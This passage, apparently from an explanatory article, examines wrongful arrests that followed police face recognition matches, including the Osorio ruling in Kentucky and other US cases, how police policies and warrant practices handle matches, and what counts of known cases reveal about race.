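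The witness is equally good in both rows, but the pick is weaker evidence after a face search because a witness is much more likely to choose an innocent lookalike than an innocent car owner. An officer who treats the two results alike will greatly overestimate the evidence from the face search. The witness's confidence does not help, because a close lookalike can produce a strong and sincere feeling of recognition.

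Police could reduce the problem by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does, for instance from further down the candidate list, so that an innocent candidate stands out less. This would be hard to do well with a shadowed or blurred image, because nobody knows what the hidden parts of the culprit's face look like. Full-length photographs with a height scale would also have helped in Williams's case. Rice and O'Toole's experiments showed that people use build to recognise one another, but a head-and-shoulders portrait doesn't show it.

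According to The New York Times, police in Detroit and Indiana may put a person found by face recognition in a lineup only if other evidence, such as fingerprints, DNA or phone data, connects that person to the crime. New York has no such rule.

Police have sometimes used identification methods more suggestive than a photo array. Garvie reports that New York detectives investigating a theft of socks texted a witness a picture of the possible match and asked whether this was "the guy you know from going into your store". A witness who receives one picture with that question has nobody else to choose and knows which answer the police expect.

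### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

No witness identified Osorio, so the court could consider what a face match is worth on its own. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) sets out the allegations. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and the man left. Ryan Kilmer, a police detective, ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software.

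The search matched the still to an old police photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile in a different man's name. The lawsuit does not explain why the detective settled on Osorio. It alleges that Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that their haircuts, head shapes and features differed. None of this shows how much of the man's face the camera caught. The two results should still have been a warning, because if they belonged to different people, at least one was wrong.

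The detective then applied for an arrest warrant, allegedly writing that he had used "investigatory tools" without mentioning face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida and took him to Kentucky. Uniting Now reports that he was in custody from 9 to 24 January 2025, though ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025 after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

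Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In early November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody has committed a crime. He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they have violated a clearly established right. He wrote that there was "good reason" to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

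The ruling is important but limited. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not found that he relied on the match alone. A federal trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts, though lawyers in similar cases will cite it.

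It also leaves open what happens when police add a photo array to the match, as they did with Dillon and Trevis Williams. Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit suggests that an array can make a claim harder to win. Detroit police arrested Woodruff over a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Dillon's complaint says that her arrest, too, followed a false match and then an array. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a judge called her ten hours in jail "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. That judge had evidence from both sides, while Meredith had only Osorio's allegations, so the two decisions don't necessarily conflict. But if courts accept an array as corroboration without asking how police found the suspect, the Kentucky rule will be easy to satisfy.

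An Ohio court had already reached a similar view of a match in a murder case. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the judge compared the match, which police had used to obtain a search warrant, to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. Clearview AI, whose software produced the match, states in its own reports that courts should not admit them as evidence. The judge's comparison is a good one, because an anonymous tip can be right and police may follow it up, but they have to check whether it is true before they act on it.

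### Months in jail

Osorio and Dillon were released fairly quickly, but Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, was not. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained in a fraud investigation. She sued in September 2026. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, by McConvey (2026), reports her allegation that Fargo police treated the face recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence. The Kentucky case raised the same legal question, so the Osorio ruling may help her, although North Dakota is in a different federal circuit.

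The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search in Dillon's case, also arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*, an incorrect face search result and a photo array led to the arrest. Richardson was extradited to Florida and spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers for treating search candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them independently.

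Christopher Gatlin was detained even longer in St Louis, for about 17 months. Police arrested him in August 2021 after searching with a blurry image from a transit camera. The case did not become public until January 2025.

Such detentions last longer when the person is arrested far from the crime. Police who arrest a local person can compare that person with the footage the same day. Someone arrested in another state may wait weeks for extradition, held by officers who have never seen the footage and have no reason to doubt the warrant. The larger and more widely shared a database is, the more often its false matches will be people who live far away. Investigators should therefore be more suspicious of a match to someone who lives far from the crime, unless they have evidence that the person travelled.

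### Mobile Fortify: a search on the street

US immigration agents can use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to search for a face without sending the picture to an examiner. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different, incorrect names for a woman who was not facing the camera.

An agent who is with the person can take another picture from the front, ask for documents or check fingerprints, which a detective with only a CCTV still cannot do. In this case the second search was useful because it contradicted the first. An agent who stops after one search would miss the contradiction, and the person has little chance to correct a wrong name if the agent trusts the app over the person's answer. A single misidentification doesn't show how often the app is wrong, or whether turned faces cause most of its errors.

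### The police argument that a match is only a lead

Police departments reply that they are not supposed to use the technology this way. Cranmore reports that New York's police say they "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology". The policies in Jacksonville Beach and Florence also treat a match as an investigative lead. In the Ohio murder case, prosecutors argued that the Clearview match was one part of a larger investigation and that traditional detective work had reinforced it, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

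The argument has force, because detectives have always followed wrong leads from tips, rumours and mistaken witnesses, and a wrong lead harms few people if somebody checks it properly. New York police say face searches have helped them solve rapes and murders. The software did not stop police from making the few phone calls that would probably have exposed the error in Dillon's and Trevis Williams's cases.

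But calling a match a lead does not specify what an officer must do with it. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* states that the Jacksonville Beach order doesn't set a standard for the quality of the probe image, list the evidence an officer needs before seeking a warrant, or require a supervisor to review the case. The order also doesn't mention angle, lighting or partly hidden faces. An officer can comply with such a policy by showing the lookalike to a witness.

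The complaint also describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. People are less likely to doubt "93%" than "he looks a bit like him", because the number looks like a measurement. A detective who has already accepted the match may then interpret everything else on the assumption that it is right. When Williams denied being the man in the pictures, the detective answered that of course he would say that. Police give little weight to a denial even without a face match, but Williams had also offered a way to test his.

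Guariglia (2025), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police fail in practice to keep the distinction between a lead and grounds for arrest. He cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers arresting people based on a match without first investigating independently, and he calls for a ban. The known cases support his claim about some officers, but they don't show that most officers act this way, because no lawsuit follows when a detective checks a false match and drops it.

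Some rules go further than a general warning but stop short of a ban, and address the actual failures. Detroit and Indiana require other evidence before a lineup. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A useful warrant rule would require officers to attach the probe image and to disclose the other candidates and any evidence that contradicts the match. Judges need the image in the application to see whether the face is turned away or in shadow.

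### What the list of known cases can show about race

By August 2025 the press had reported at least ten wrongful arrests after the use of face recognition, and ZME Science notes that most of those arrested were people of colour. Dillon's complaint puts the number at 15 by July 2026. These counts are not enough to calculate an error rate.

Nobody knows how many searches US police have run, or how many were for suspects of each ethnicity. The invented figures below show two situations that would produce the same list of ten arrests.

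| | Searches for Black suspects | Wrongful arrests | Searches for white suspects | Wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 8,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Situation 2 | 4,000 | 8 | 6,000 | 2 |

In the first situation, every search has the same one-in-1,000 risk of leading to a wrongful arrest, and the imbalance comes entirely from whom police search for. In the second, a search for a Black suspect is six times as likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. The cause could then be the algorithm, the pictures, or officers and witnesses who check some matches less carefully than others. Black people bear most of the harm in both situations, but a fairer algorithm would do little to reduce it in the first.

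Tests such as the one on the British police database show that some algorithms make more false matches for Black people, so the technology may well contribute to wrongful arrests. But nobody has shown that this difference in error rates caused any of the arrests described here. Even an algorithm with equal error rates will sometimes match the wrong man, and the culprit in Dillon's case was white.

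Databases of arrest photographs add another inequality. Albert Fox Cahn, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Cranmore that because arrests in New York are biased, face searches will disproportionately target Black, Latino and Asian people. Williams's photograph was in the database because police had arrested him a week before the crime, on an assault charge that prosecutors later dropped. Adding driving licence photographs, as Florida does, spreads the risk more evenly but extends it to millions of people whom police have never arrested.

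The list is also unrepresentative, because nearly everyone on it could prove they were somewhere else, through phone data, an employer or a home in another state. An innocent person who lives near the crime and was alone at the time has no such proof, and may accept a plea bargain or go to prison without anyone finding the error. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale, always maintained that FACES had produced a false match from a poor photograph. According to Dillon's complaint, courts denied Lynch the material he needed to challenge the match, so whether it was false remains unresolved.

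Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021 at the request of police in Maryland, and the public learned of it in April 2026. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes Jason Killinger, arrested in Reno in 2023. Dillon's complaint omits both Killinger and Osorio from its account of earlier arrests, although Osorio had already sued. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and a rise from one year to the next may reflect more reporting, more searches or more errors.
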